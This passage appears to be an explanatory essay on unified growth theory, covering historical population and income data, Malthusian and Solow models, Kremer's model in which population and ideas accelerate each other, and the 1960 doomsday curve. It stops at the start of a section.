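# Unified growth theory: models that fit all of economic history without predicting explosive growth

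## The historical record and the basic ideas of growth models

Unified growth theory is a branch of economics that tries to explain all of economic history with one model. That history includes the thousands of years in which living standards hardly changed, the takeoff that began around 1800, the fall in birth rates that followed, and the steady growth of rich countries since. Economists built the first such models around 2000.

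Over thousands of years, growth sped up from a minute fraction of 1% a year to several per cent. Yet in the countries with the most advanced technology, which economists call the frontier, income per person has grown at nearly the same rate since the 19th century. A formula that fits the acceleration usually predicts further acceleration, and some such formulas reach infinite output within a few decades. A formula that fits the steady growth gives implausibly low incomes when extended into the past. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) puts income per person in the West in 1820 at $1,240 a year, in 1990 dollars. If incomes had grown at 2% a year until then, the figure for 1500 would be about $2.

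### The record

The rows up to 1913 in the table below come from the economist Angus Maddison's reconstructions, as used in Galor's *From Stagnation to Growth* (2004). The row for 2026 combines a United Nations population projection, reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), with the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for world output, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The American figures come from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Total output grows at roughly the sum of the other two rates.

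| Period | World population at the end | Population growth, % a year | Growth of income per person, % a year | Growth of total output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 268 million (from 231 million) | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.02 |
| 1000–1500 | 438 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1500–1820 | 1,041 million | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 1820–1870 | – | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 1870–1913 | – | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
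| 2026 (forecast) | 8,301 million (mid-year) | 0.83 | about 2.3 | 3.1 |
| United States since 1820 | – | 2.9 in the 1820s, 0.7 in the 2010s | 1.7 | – |

In 1990 dollars, world income per person stayed around $450 a year in the first millennium and below $670 from 1000 to 1820. Between 1820 and 2020 it rose by 1,271%, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which is nearly a fourteen-fold increase, or about 1.3% a year on average.

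The acceleration began long before the period covered by the table. Jones cites estimates by the economist Michael Kremer in which the human population grew from about 125,000 in 1 million BCE to 4 million in 10,000 BCE, a rate of 0.00035% a year. The growth rate did not rise steadily, though. Population growth averaged 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700, according to figures in Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), so growth in the first millennium of the common era was slower than the average for the whole farming age. Population growth is no longer accelerating. Its rate peaked at 2.2% a year in 1962 and 1963 and has since more than halved.

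American income per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars). On a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant percentage growth rate, the path is close to straight. Jones gives an average of 2.03% a year for 1870–2007. Income per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it had passed its previous peak. Growth averaged 1.76% before 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007, including 2.50% between 1950 and 1973 and 1.82% over the next two decades. These changes are small compared with the rise in world growth from 0.05% to 1.3% a year between the 18th century and the eve of the First World War. The steadiness is clearest in the United States. For Western Europe and the United States together, growth rose from 1.24% a year in 1820–1900 to 1.94% in 1900–2006, so the West as a whole was still speeding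 up well after 1820.

Little of this record was measured directly. United Nations population estimates start in 1950, and the 2024 revision draws on 1,910 censuses, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD. Official American output figures start in 1929. In documentation accompanying Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), the researchers who continue Maddison's work warn that no official statistics fully cover the components of national output before 1900. Historians mostly infer early incomes from wages and the share of people living in towns. Tax records allow something closer to a proper estimate in a few places: England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations of income per person before 1820, and the 2023 edition has close to 2,800. The incomes in the first three rows of the table come from the older, smaller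 dataset, so they are weak evidence for choosing between models.

### Land, labour and ideas

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output from the inputs that go into it. A simple one for a farming economy is

Y = A × L^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

where Y is output, L the number of workers, T the amount of land, and A the level of technology, meaning how much people know how to get out of a given amount of labour and land. The exponents are only for illustration.

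Suppose the population doubles while land and technology stay the same. Output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), about 1.59, so each person has about 21% less. Economists call this diminishing returns to labour. Each extra worker still adds output, but less than the one before, because each has less land to work. The reverse happened in England when the Black Death of 1348–49 cut the population from about 6 million to about 3.5 million. Over the next 150 years, as Galor recounts, real wages tripled. Then the population recovered, and by the 1560s wages were back near their level before the plague.

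In the same formula, an improvement in technology of about 26% can support twice as many people at the same income per person. If families raise more surviving children whenever incomes rise, the improvement eventually leads to a larger population rather than higher incomes. Galor's example is China, where the population grew from 103 million to 381 million between 1500 and 1820, while income per person was roughly $600 a year at both dates.

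Technology differs from land and labour because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with the code for a spreadsheet program. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but somebody only has to write the code once. So income per person depends on the number of machines per person, but on the total stock of ideas.

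Jones uses a replication argument to draw out what this implies. A firm can double a factory's output by building an identical one next to it, with identical land, machines and workers, and it doesn't have to invent the product again. Doubling all the rival inputs (those that only one person can use at a time) therefore doubles output, so doubling the ideas as well must more than double it, which economists call increasing returns to scale. In the formula above, doubling workers, land and technology together quadruples output.

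A larger population thus lowers income per person by crowding the land, but it also raises income by including more people who might have an idea that everyone can use. Whether growth speeds up depends on which effect is stronger and on what people do with the extra income.

### Steady states and the three regimes

An economy in a steady state stays there unless something disturbs it. Growth economists usually use the term to mean a balanced growth path, where every variable grows at a constant percentage rate, which may be zero. In a steady state, income can stay near subsistence or grow at 2% a year forever. Some steady states are also stable, meaning that the economy gradually returns to them after a shock, as English wages did after the plague.

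Galor divides history into three regimes. The first is the Malthusian regime, named after Thomas Malthus, who described its logic in 1798. In this regime, better technology raised population but left income per person near subsistence. "Subsistence" here means the level to which incomes kept returning, which can be well above what a person needs to survive.

In the post-Malthusian regime, which began in Western Europe early in the 19th century, technology improved fast enough to outpace population growth. Higher incomes still led to larger families, so population growth rose along with income growth. Annual growth in Western European income per person rose from 0.15% between 1500 and 1820 to 0.95% between 1820 and 1870, while annual population growth rose from 0.26% to about 0.7%.

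The modern growth regime came with the demographic transition, which began in Western Europe around the 1870s. Birth rates fell, which ended the positive link between income and population growth. Economists disagree about what caused the fall. After it, improvements in technology mostly raised income per person. In Europe, led by the United Kingdom, population growth accounted for about two thirds of the growth in total output before 1820, 40% between 1820 and 1870, and about 20% between 1929 and 1990.

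Other regions went through the same phases later. Africa, Latin America and most of Asia took off in the late 19th century or later, and population growth in the less developed regions slowed only in the second half of the 20th. World totals therefore combine regions that were in different phases at the same date. This makes them smoother than the history of any single country, and it explains why world population growth could peak some ninety years after birth rates began to fall in Western Europe.

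The hard part of building such a model is explaining how the economy leaves the Malthusian regime. *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor, 2025) describes the Malthusian steady state as globally stable, so the economy returns to it from any starting point, even after a plague or a good invention. A model that starts there and reaches modern growth without an outside push needs some slowly changing quantity that eventually makes the steady state disappear.

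### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If a quantity y grows at a constant rate s, then dy/dt = s·y, and y doubles at regular intervals, about every 35 years at 2% a year. Growth of 0.02% a year is also exponential if the rate stays constant, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast.

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. World population grew like this for centuries. According to Our World in Data, it took nearly seven hundred years to double from 0.25 to 0.5 billion, a level it reached in the middle of the 16th century, and 37 years to double from 2.5 to 5 billion, from 1950 to 1987.

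Hyperbolic growth is the case in which the rate rises with a power of the level:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B greater than zero

The growth rate is then s·y^B, so y grows faster in percentage terms as it gets bigger. If B = 1 and the growth rate starts at 1% a year, the first doubling takes 50 years, by which time the rate is 2%. The second takes 25 years, the third 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so y doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite after a century.

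The best-known application is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. As Roodman recounts, their fitted curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, with growth of less than 1% a year. The curve had fitted the past remarkably well, but population growth began to slow within a few years of publication.

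Growth can be superexponential without output becoming infinite at a particular date. A 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee, which Roodman discusses, produces double exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. Output in the model stays finite at every date, though it soon becomes implausibly large.

An explosive model is a growth model in which the growth rate rises without limit when the model is run forward, usually producing infinite output at a finite date. "Explosive growth" often means something else. Tom Davidson, a colleague of David Roodman's at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the phrase for growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. At that pace output doubles in under three years, against about 23 years at the rate forecast for 2026. Davidson's definition depends on the growth rate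 at a given moment, while whether a model is explosive depends on its whole path. An economy that sped up to 40% growth a year and stayed there would meet Davidson's definition, but a model of that path would not be explosive. An explosive model can spend ten thousand years growing at a small fraction of 1% a year, though any that runs to infinity must pass 30% on the way.

### Two families of models

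Unified models, broadly defined, generate stagnation, takeoff and sustained growth from one set of equations. Oded Galor, who coined the name "unified growth theory" in 2005, sets a stricter standard. He requires that technology, population and income all evolve inside the model, and that the model produce both the demographic transition and the escape from the Malthusian regime. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model does not meet this standard because its path of technology is set from outside the model. The broader definition includes it, as well as Galor and David Weil's 2000 model and Charles Jones's 2001 model.

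Models that predict explosive growth include von Foerster's curve, Kremer's 1993 work and, later, Roodman's model, which fits a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. In that fit, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, since it would break the laws of physics. He treats the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

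Nearly all the models in both families start from diminishing returns on fixed land, and many include a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas and better ideas support more people. The families differ on what happens after the takeoff. Roodman argues that acceleration is easy to explain, because increasing returns produce it almost on their own, and that standard models produce steady growth only when their builders assume it. If so, anyone who proposes a model that ends in steady growth has to show what makes the growth steady.

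## Why models with a fixed rate of technological progress miss the acceleration

In the standard growth model, growth is steady because the economist assumes a fixed rate of technological progress. In 1956 Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* showed how an economy that saves and invests settles onto a balanced growth path. Trevor Swan published the same basic model that year, as Dimand and Spencer (2009) recount in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*, but Solow's version became the standard one. Neither version explains the rate at which technology improves. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked at papers that project world output to 2100 without explosive growth, and most of them also took technological progress as given.

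### The Solow model

The economy makes a single product, which people either consume or invest. Output depends on capital K (machines, buildings and so on), the number of workers L, and technology. A convenient version is

Y = K^α × (E × L)^(1−α)

where E is the level of technology, expressed as a multiple of each worker's effort, and α is a number between 0 and 1, often put at about one third. People save a fixed fraction s of output and invest all of it, so capital grows by s × Y each year. The number of workers grows at a fixed rate n and technology at a fixed rate g. Economists call n and g exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the model.

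The long-run growth rate follows in a few lines. Capital grows at the percentage rate s × Y/K. For that rate to stay constant, Y/K has to stay constant, so output and capital must grow at the same rate. Call it x. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, each weighted by its exponent, so the production function gives

x = αx + (1−α)(n + g)

and the solution is x = n + g. Output grows at the rate of population growth plus the rate of technology growth, and output per worker grows at g. If population grows at 1% a year and technology at 2%, output grows at 3%. The saving rate has dropped out of the answer.

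(Solow's paper has a slip at this point. It applies technology to the whole production function, which only rescales g, but then prints a growth rate for output that is lower than the one for capital. That can't last when investment is a fixed share of output.)

The economy also converges to this path from any starting point with some capital. If capital is scarce, each unit produces a lot of output, so investment is large relative to the existing stock and capital grows faster than n + g. As capital accumulates, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and capital growth slows to n + g. If capital is too plentiful, it grows more slowly than n + g at first, and its growth then rises to that rate.

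### Growth from capital runs down

Investment can make an economy grow faster than g for a while. But this extra growth is fastest at the start and then slows, so a long investment boom can't explain why growth sped up over history. Suppose an economy has no technological progress, population growth of 1% a year and α equal to one third, and starts with an eighth of its steady-state capital per worker. Output per worker at first grows at 1% a year. By the time capital per worker reaches half its steady-state level, growth has slowed to 0.2% a year, and it keeps falling towards zero.

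A rise in the saving rate also speeds up growth, but its effect is limited. In England, investment rose from 6% of output in 1760 to 11.7% in 1831, according to figures Galor cites. With α at one third, steady-state output per worker varies with the square root of the saving rate, so this near-doubling eventually raises output per worker by about 40% and then adds nothing more to growth. For saving alone to produce the nearly fourteen-fold rise in world income per person since 1820, the saving rate would have to rise by a factor of nearly 200, which is impossible for any society that already saves more than about 0.5% of its income.

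Solow found exceptions to the steady state in which capital stays so productive that capital and income per worker rise without limit, even without technological progress. But as long as returns to capital diminish at all, the growth rate of capital per worker falls over time, so these cases don't produce a lasting acceleration either.

### Letting population respond to income

The obvious repair is to let population growth vary with income, as Solow did near the end of the paper. Suppose population shrinks when incomes are very low, grows when they are somewhat higher, and grows more slowly when they are higher still. The model can then have a stable steady state at a low income and an unstable one at a higher income. After a small burst of investment, the economy returns to the lower steady state, but a burst large enough to carry it past the upper one starts a self-sustaining rise in income.

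This looks much like stagnation followed by takeoff, but the burst has to come from outside the model. Galor explains that the poor state isn't really Malthusian either, because Solow's production function has constant returns to capital and labour together, so doubling both doubles output. Solow acknowledged that this leaves out scarce land, and suggested picturing a country where farmers can keep clearing wilderness at the same cost per acre. Population growth there doesn't make land scarcer. When an invention raises income, population grows faster and spreads capital a little thinner, which reverses some of the gain but leaves the rest permanent.

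If output were A × L, output per worker would not depend on the number of workers. A 26% improvement in technology would then make everyone 26% richer permanently, however many children they had. In the farming formula, the same improvement eventually doubled the population instead. Malthusian stagnation therefore requires both diminishing returns to labour and families that have more children when their income rises.

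Galor uses a 1995 model by Marvin Goodfriend and John McDermott to show what goes wrong when a model leaves out the limited supply of land. The model takes the rate of population growth as given, and denser settlement lets people specialise more, which eventually sets off economic growth. Because land never runs short, the model implies that incomes have been rising ever since markets appeared more than 5,000 years ago.

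### Adding land

So the repair needs land too. Write the farming formula with general exponents:

Y = A × L^β × X^(1−β)

Here X is the amount of land, which is fixed, and A is technology, now multiplying the whole expression. Dividing by L gives income per person, A × (X/L)^(1−β). Its growth rate is

technology growth − (1−β) × population growth

The second term is the cost of crowding. Now suppose that population grows faster when income is higher, and that technology improves at a fixed rate. Income settles at the level where families raise just enough children for crowding to cancel the improvement. If income rises above that level, population growth speeds up and pushes it back down. At the steady level income per person is constant, so

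technology growth = (1−β) × population growth

This is a Malthusian regime, in which better technology leads to a larger population rather than lastingly higher incomes. The equation also lets us infer the growth rate of technology from population growth, for which there are at least rough estimates. The next table shows the results for a land exponent of one third.

| Period | Population growth, % a year | Technology growth required, % a year |
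|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Technology growth has to rise about thirteenfold between the first millennium and 1500–1820. The assumed exponent of one third doesn't affect this multiple because it cancels out, but rounding does. The population totals for the years 1 and 1000 imply growth of about 0.015% a year, which makes the rise eighteenfold. Income also wasn't quite constant. If it grew by 0.05% a year after 1000, as Maddison estimates, technology had to improve fast enough to support that growth too, which raises the multiple above twenty. The estimates are shaky, but both corrections increase the required acceleration.

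A single fixed rate of technological progress fits population history badly, whether the rate is projected forwards or backwards. If technology had kept growing at its first-millennium rate, world population would have risen from 268 million in 1000 to about 316 million in 1820, rather than the actual 1,041 million or so. Projecting the 1500–1820 rate backwards gives a population below 8 million in the year 1, compared with an estimated 231 million, and below one person around 5900 BCE.

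A fixed rate rules out the takeoff as well. Suppose that population cannot grow faster than 3% a year, because there is a limit to how many children families can raise. With a land exponent of one third, crowding can then cancel at most 1% of technology growth a year. If technology always improves faster than that, income per person was never stagnant. If it always improves more slowly, income never escapes. The economy has to cross from one side of the line to the other, and with a constant rate it can't. (Hansen and Prescott get one takeoff out of two fixed rates, by giving the economy a second technology to switch to.)

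An economist can make a fixed-rate model reproduce the population record by putting in a different rate of technology growth for each period. But the economist works out those rates from that same record, so the model still cannot generate the acceleration itself.

### Models that explain innovation

Economists have long been unhappy with a theory of growth that leaves technology unexplained. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made it the result of deliberate research by firms hoping to profit from new designs. The central equation is

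dA/dt = δ × H × A

where A is the number of designs so far, H is the human capital (skills acquired through education and training) that goes into research, and δ measures how productive research is. Researchers can draw on every earlier design, which is why A appears on the right-hand side. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ × H.

Here the growth rate depends on choices inside the model. Anything that makes research pay better relative to manufacturing draws skilled people into research and raises H. But the total stock of human capital is fixed, so once people have divided it between the two activities, the growth rate is constant. Romer called the endless growth "more like an assumption than a result". It depends on research productivity rising in exact proportion to A. If each new design helped later researchers a little less than that, skilled people would move back into manufacturing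 and growth would slow.

In Romer's model, an economy with too little human capital does no research and doesn't grow. Romer suggested that this might be relevant to history, but this state doesn't match the Malthusian regime, in which technology kept improving and population rising. And because human capital is fixed in the model, an economy that begins in this state never leaves it.

In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, for which they shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, each successful innovator holds a monopoly until somebody else's better product takes the market. Long-run growth depends on how often innovations arrive and how large they are. Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, argues that the model suits economies that have already escaped stagnation, and is most informative about why some of them grow faster than others. The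 Nobel Prize Committee's *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) likewise treats innovation-driven growth as something advanced countries have had for about two centuries.

Neither model was meant to explain birth rates. Romer held population constant and noted that this ruled out any analysis of fertility. Galor finds that, with few exceptions, growth models that do include decisions about children reproduce the fall in population growth after the demographic transition but not the rise before it, because their builders had modern data in mind. Most endogenous growth models also imply that faster population growth makes income per person grow faster, which is hard to reconcile with what has happened in rich countries since the transition.

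These gaps all come from the facts that economists set out to explain. Jones and Romer (2010) point out in *The New Kaldor Facts* that Nicholas Kaldor's list of the regularities of modern growth, which guided much of the early work, focused on physical capital alone. Their updated list adds ideas, institutions, population and human capital, which let economists at least ask why growth sped up.

Galor considers it a fault in a model of modern growth that it fails for the year 1000, and criticizes theories about societies "parachuted" into the modern regime. Such theories cover very little of the past. Galor (2009), in *Comparative Economic Development*, puts the industrial era at about 0.2% of human existence, and the period since the demographic transition is even shorter. Galor worries that separate models for separate eras, each accurate in its own period, won't fit together, and that predictions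 from any one of them are fragile.

Whether a growth model needs to fit all of economic history seems to depend on the question. An economist who wants to know how much a higher saving rate would raise American incomes loses little by ignoring the Middle Ages. Solow's paper opens by saying that every theory makes assumptions that are not quite true, but that an assumption needs to be realistic if the conclusions depend sensitively on it. Assuming a fixed rate of technological progress is harmless for the question about saving, but it can't tell us whether growth will speed up, slow down or stay the same, because the assumption already determines the answer.

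In Romer's equation, growth is proportional to the human capital in research, which Romer held constant largely to keep the mathematics manageable. But the number of people can keep rising even though years of schooling per person can't. If better technology supports more people, and some of them have new ideas, the growth rate can rise with population instead of being fixed by assumption.

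## How population and ideas accelerate each other

In a Malthusian economy, new ideas raise output, the extra output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Davidson uses this loop to explain why growth sped up over the past 10,000 years.

The loop was powerful because population and technology were both accumulable inputs, which grow when output grows. Capital is accumulable too, but on its own it runs into diminishing returns, as in Solow's model. Increasing population and technology together avoids this problem. In the farming formula with an exponent of two thirds on labour, doubling both multiplies output by 2 × 2^(2/3), or about 3.2, even with the same amount of land.

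### From subsistence to infinity

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the loop into a few equations, starting from the farming formula with technology A, population L and a fixed amount of land. To keep the mathematics simple, Kremer lets population adjust instantly, so income per person never leaves subsistence. Each level of technology then supports exactly one size of population. As in the last section, with 1−β as the land exponent,

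population growth = technology growth / (1−β)

With a land exponent of one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The new part is an equation for technology. Suppose each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. Then

technology growth = r × L

where r is research productivity per person. Putting the two equations together gives

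population growth = s × L, where s = r / (1−β)

So the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. A world with twice as many people grows twice as fast.

Written as a rate of change, this is dL/dt = s × L². It is easier to see where that leads by following the reciprocal, 1/L. Its rate of change is −(dL/dt)/L², which is just −s. The reciprocal falls by the same amount every year:

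1/L(t) = 1/L(0) − s × t

Because 1/L falls in a straight line from a positive starting value, it reaches zero at a finite date, when L becomes infinite. The time this takes is 1/(s × L(0)), or one divided by the starting growth rate. A population that starts out growing at 0.5% a year would become infinite after 200 years, and one that starts at 2% would do so after 50.

Ideas spread between countries, even if slowly, so the relevant population is that of the whole area ideas can reach, which for most of the Old World's history was very large. Kremer uses this point to answer the objection that small countries can be rich and large ones poor. Belgium, for example, did not have to invent most of the technology it uses.

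China and India are a harder case, because both had enormous populations and, in modern times, low research output per person. Perhaps crowding makes people too poor to invent. Kremer allows for this by letting r, each person's chance of inventing, rise with income. With a land exponent of one third, 1% more people lowers income by only about a third of 1%, so extra people reduce total inventions only if r rises faster than the cube of income. In the Malthusian regime, population grew because technology had improved, so income did not fall over the centuries.

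### How strong the feedback has to be

In the general hyperbolic equation, growth rate = s·y^B, y can be population or output. Kremer's simple model is the case B = 1, and B = 0 gives ordinary exponential growth. If B is between 0 and 1, each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, which is less than two, so growth speeds up more gently. It still reaches infinity at a finite date. From the solution that Roodman gives, the wait is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. At 1% growth, that is 100 years when B = 1, 200 years when B = 0.5 and 1,000 years when B = 0.1. (Roodman's own estimate for world output is 0.55.)

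The value of B depends on how research works. Kremer also uses a more flexible equation, based on one by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = r × L^ψ × A^φ

Here φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further invention, and ψ allows for researchers who help each other or duplicate each other's work. The simple model has φ = 1 and ψ = 1. If φ is below 1, a growing stock of technology makes it harder to achieve the same percentage improvement. Combining this equation with the Malthusian one gives

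B = ψ − (1−φ)(1−β)

If ψ = 1, the land exponent is one third and φ = 0, each inventor adds the same absolute amount to technology however advanced it already is. B is then two thirds, and population still explodes. The acceleration stops only if φ is −2 or lower, whereas with a fixed population, growth accelerates only if φ is above 1. The difference comes from the Malthusian response, in which every 1% improvement in technology adds about 3% to the number of potential inventors.

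Groth (2014), in *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, works through the same cases. If the feedback is too weak, population and knowledge grow ever more slowly, and the economy never leaves the Malthusian regime. At exactly the borderline value, growth is steady and the economy still never takes off. Steady growth therefore requires one exact value, while acceleration occurs over a wide range of values.

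Kremer uses modern data to rule out the possibility that technology accelerated by itself and population simply followed. For that to match the population record, φ would have to be about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and with φ = 4 that doubling would have made it improve eight times as fast.

Kremer built on Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which already joined population and technology in a feedback loop. In Lee's model, doubling the population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology, whereas in Kremer's simple model it doubles that rate. Roodman explains that this is why Lee's model never reaches infinity. Lee also followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer objects that income and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. If hardship drove people to invent, they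 should have tried less hard as their incomes rose.

### The doomsday forecast

The hyperbolic equation for population is older than these economic models. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, began by comparing people with other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete with each other. But people can communicate, so they can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may do better against nature. The gap between birth and death rates could therefore widen as the population grew.

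They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent B came out at about 1.01, almost exactly the value in Kremer's simple model. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and it reached infinity in 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, interviewed the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Roodman suspects the three chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

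The forecast held up surprisingly well for a while. The historian Alan MacEachern, also interviewed by Gibbs, dates its failure to around 1993. In 1990 the curve gave a population of 5.0 billion, and the actual figure was 5.3 billion. Population growth had been slowing for more than 25 years by then, but population had been ahead of the curve, which took time to catch up. The curve then rose much faster than the population, reaching about 480 billion people by the middle of 2026, when the actual figure was 8.3 billion.

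Von Foerster probably never believed in the date. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, describes it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to use an unchanging model for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to act before the planet's limits forced a change. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the average family to just over two children, which meant roughly halving the birth rate. Fertility did roughly halve, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to figures Roodman cites, but the equation could not represent that change.

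### A date that moves

Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. We can test this sort of claim with any two population estimates. When B = 1, the reciprocal of population falls in a straight line over time, so two estimates are enough to find the date when the formula predicts infinite population.

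Maddison estimates that world population was 0.438 billion in 1500 and 1.041 billion in 1820. The reciprocals are 2.283 and 0.961, a fall of 1.322 in 320 years, or about 0.0041 a year. At that rate, the reciprocal would reach zero after another 232 years, so population would become infinite in about 2052. The next table repeats the calculation for earlier periods and for the population estimates in Kremer's paper.

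| Line drawn through | Infinity date, Maddison's figures | Infinity date, Kremer's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 1000 | after 7000 | about 2788 |
| 1000 and 1500 | about 2288 | about 2328 |
| 1500 and 1820 (1800 for Kremer) | about 2052 | about 2068 |

If population growth had been proportional to population throughout, with the same s, each column would show a single date. Instead the date comes closer, because the growth rate rose by more than population did. The fall in birth rates can't explain this, because it came after all these years.

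Choosing a different B doesn't solve the problem. A value of about 1.6 would put Maddison's figures for 1000, 1500 and 1820 on one curve, but fitting the figures for 1, 1000 and 1500 takes a value of about 7. Bad data probably explains some of the early drift. John Durand's estimates, which Kremer also used, have population growing from 300 million to only 310 million in the first millennium, and a line through those two points reaches zero around the year 31,000. But a forecaster in 800 would have struggled even with Kremer's own figures, because a line through years 1 and 800 reaches zero around 3500.

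So the long acceleration is real, but the date when the curve reaches infinity depends heavily on which centuries we fit it to. The 1960 paper's error of 5.5 years doesn't include this uncertainty, because it was calculated by assuming that one curve applies to the whole period.

The projected date of infinite population has moved further into the future since the 1960s. At the peak growth rate of 2.2% a year in 1962 and 1963, the same rule gave a date about 45 years away, around 2008. At the 0.83% forecast for 2026, it gives a date 120 years away, around 2146.

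### Kremer's population regressions

Kremer tested the theory on population estimates from 1 million BCE to 1990, which give 37 growth rates. He fitted a straight line to the data by regression and found that population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. If technology had improved at a rate unrelated to population, the line would have been flat. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Giving more weight to longer periods reduced this to 62% but hardly changed the slope.

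Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Random errors in the estimates shouldn't create the pattern. If a historian underestimates the population at one date, growth after that date looks too fast. Such errors would make small populations seem to grow quickly, whereas the theory predicts that they grow slowly.

The fitted line misses by a lot in parts of the distant past, though. In Kremer's data, population doubled from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BCE, or about 0.07% growth a year, but the line gives only 0.004%. Between 200 and 400 CE the line gives about 0.1%, but population did not grow at all. These misses barely affect the regression because they are tiny in absolute terms, so the fit of 92% mostly reflects recent centuries. Kremer suggests that settling new land may have added to growth before 200 BCE, and he prefers to compare long periods,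 over which fluctuations average out. Measured this way, growth rose from below 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE to 0.037% from then to the year 1, and to 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600.

Something else may also have sped up at the same time. The calendar year by itself explains almost nothing, but Kremer found that an exponential function of the year, with a suitable constant, could take over population's role in the regression. He replies that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over this period. That is a reason to prefer population as the explanation, but it comes from theory, not the regression.

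After the 1960s, population kept rising but its growth rate no longer rose in proportion. In Kremer's data, growth peaks at 2.02% a year in the 1960s, then slips to 1.86% in the 1970s and 1.81% in the 1980s, when the fitted line gives 1.94% and 2.33%. The break is not statistically clear-cut, and one of Kremer's tests finds little sign of it. But wars and epidemics had caused the earlier shortfalls, whereas this one came while incomes were rising. The shortfall is now unmistakable, since for a population of 8.3 billion the line gives growth of about 4.3% a year, roughly five times the actual rate.

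### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

Many things changed over the single history of world population, so Kremer sought something closer to an experiment by comparing regions that had lost contact with each other. When the ice melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges and largely separated five regions: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

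By 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia came third, and its people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

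| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.001 | 0 | – |

If land area had nothing to do with technology, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included. But these odds come from only five cases, and one more isolated region that broke the pattern would have weakened the result considerably. Anything else that correlates with land area would also produce the same ranking. For example, a larger landmass probably has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

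The numbers fit less well than the ranking. The model correctly predicts that population density barely rose in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. To match the Old World, it also needs an s more than six times the regression estimate. Kremer points to differences in land quality, uncertain dates of separation and poor estimates of the starting population, and admits that the simple research equation may be wrong. The comparison is useful evidence against theories in which population has no effect on technology, but we can't use it to determine whether B is 1 or 0.5.

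### When population can't keep up

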